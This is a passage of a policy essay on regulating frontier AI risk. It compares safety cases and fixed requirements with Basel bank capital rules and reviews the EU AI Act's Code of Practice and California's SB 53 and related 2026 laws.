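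Under such a rule, the model in the example may go on sale as soon as its developer has met every requirement on the list. The developer gains nothing by arguing that the risk is 0.5% rather than 1%, and an inspector can check each requirement.

Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards are "rigid and static", whereas a safety case can change with the system. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk, roughly the large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's rules for such models expected them to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. But in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing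 laws* (2026), California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, objecting that it based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model would be used in high-risk settings.

An outdated threshold is easier to fix than a list of required safeguards that is too weak. Safeguards that are ample for a risk of 0.001% may be far too weak for a risk of 1%, and a developer that has met the list may see no reason to do more. Basel's draft formula had this weakness, since it barely distinguished the riskiest banks from the least risky. For AI, the right decision will sometimes be not to release the model, and a checklist of safeguards can't lead to that decision.

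### How far the comparison with banks goes

Capital helps a bank survive losses after they occur. UBS lost $2.3 billion and stayed in business because it had enough money to absorb the loss. An AI developer can't hold a reserve that reverses deaths from an epidemic, so a requirement for AI has to prevent the harm. Mistakes in the requirement are therefore more serious than in banking, which is a reason both to distrust a low risk estimate and to avoid relying on a crude list of requirements.

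A regulator can also set a capital requirement at any level, so it can ask one bank to hold 10% more than another. The Basel formula uses a bank's income to set the requirement, and the Committee had millions of recorded losses to help it judge how risk grows with size.

AI has no agreed equivalent. Anthropic's contractors used its models without being customers, so a formula based on sales would have missed them. A company may earn nothing from a model whose weights anyone can download, yet it can never withdraw that model. Computing power is a poor measure too, because later models often do more with less of it. A regulator can use sales or computing power to choose which companies to cover, but neither shows how much protection a model needs.

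Developers resemble banks much more closely in their incentive to understate risk. Both know more about their own risks than any regulator does, and both save money by reporting a low figure. The temptation may be greater for a developer, because an estimate just below a limit lets it sell a whole product, whereas a bank that understated its estimate by a quarter saved some capital.

A risk estimate that nobody can check shouldn't reduce what a developer has to do, but it can be a reason to do more. The Basel rules treat credit risk similarly. They let banks use their own models but limit how far these can lower a bank's capital requirement. The developer in the example would have to meet the minimum list even if it believed the 0.001% estimate. The possibility of a 1% risk would be a reason to add safeguards, or to limit access to a small group until there is better evidence.

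### What the European Union requires

The EU's rules combine thresholds with something like a safety case. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and one way to comply is to follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimates don't have to be numerical, and the code gives "moderate" as an example.

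The company must also define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company may develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

The company decides how much risk is acceptable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the important point is that it must decide in advance, so it can't adjust its tolerance just before a release. This constraint is real but fairly weak, because the code also lets a company update its framework if it records how and why.

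The code's most useful requirement is a safety margin. The company has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for safeguards that people get round or switch off, and for errors in the assessment itself, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Anthropic would therefore have to consider that it overlooked inactive classifiers in its February rating. But the code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so a company with a limit of 0.1% might aim for 0.01%, to allow for a tenfold error, or for 0.09%. The model in the example, with a middle estimate of 0.03%, would meet the 0.09% target but not the 0.01% target.

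Before release, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision. The report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the model's full capabilities, which is close to comparing residual risk with inherent risk. It must also list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, so a company that took this seriously would have to say in advance what would prove it wrong. Google DeepMind's framework does not do this.

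The code also makes companies divide up responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This resembles the named owner that Feakins and colleagues want, with other people assigned to check the owner's work.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and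 Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Checking the companies' reasoning will take many skilled people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

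### What American law requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, gives developers even more freedom. Its main section (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and review them before a release. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Normally every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

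According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, SB 53 covered companies with yearly revenue of at least $500 million and defined catastrophic risk by a model's ability to kill or injure 50 or more people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. These figures determine which companies and harms the law covers, but the law sets no limit on how likely such a harm may be.

The law does forbid a developer to make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule will be much easier to apply to a claim that classifiers screen 99.9% of conversations than to a risk rating of "low". A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to publish only the vaguer rating.

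The Office of the Governor of California (2025) lists other ways to hold developers to account. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties, whistleblowers have legal protection, and both companies and the public can report safety incidents. But the advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on tips, media reports and suspicion. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Trust but Verify*, describing SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies can verify their claims. They also say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. New York and Illinois already have similar frameworks.

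California began to fill the gap in September 2026 with two more laws. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for organisations to assess AI systems from 1 January 2027, and requires them to have suitable expertise and remain independent of the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. Developers can still decline independent assessment under SB 813, and those with the weakest controls have the most reason to do so.

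By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. OpenAI supported both of California's new laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, which would put capability thresholds into national law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that four measures recur in American state bills and international rules: a safety framework, public disclosure of it, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risk. A developer could comply with all four without stating how much risk it considers too much.
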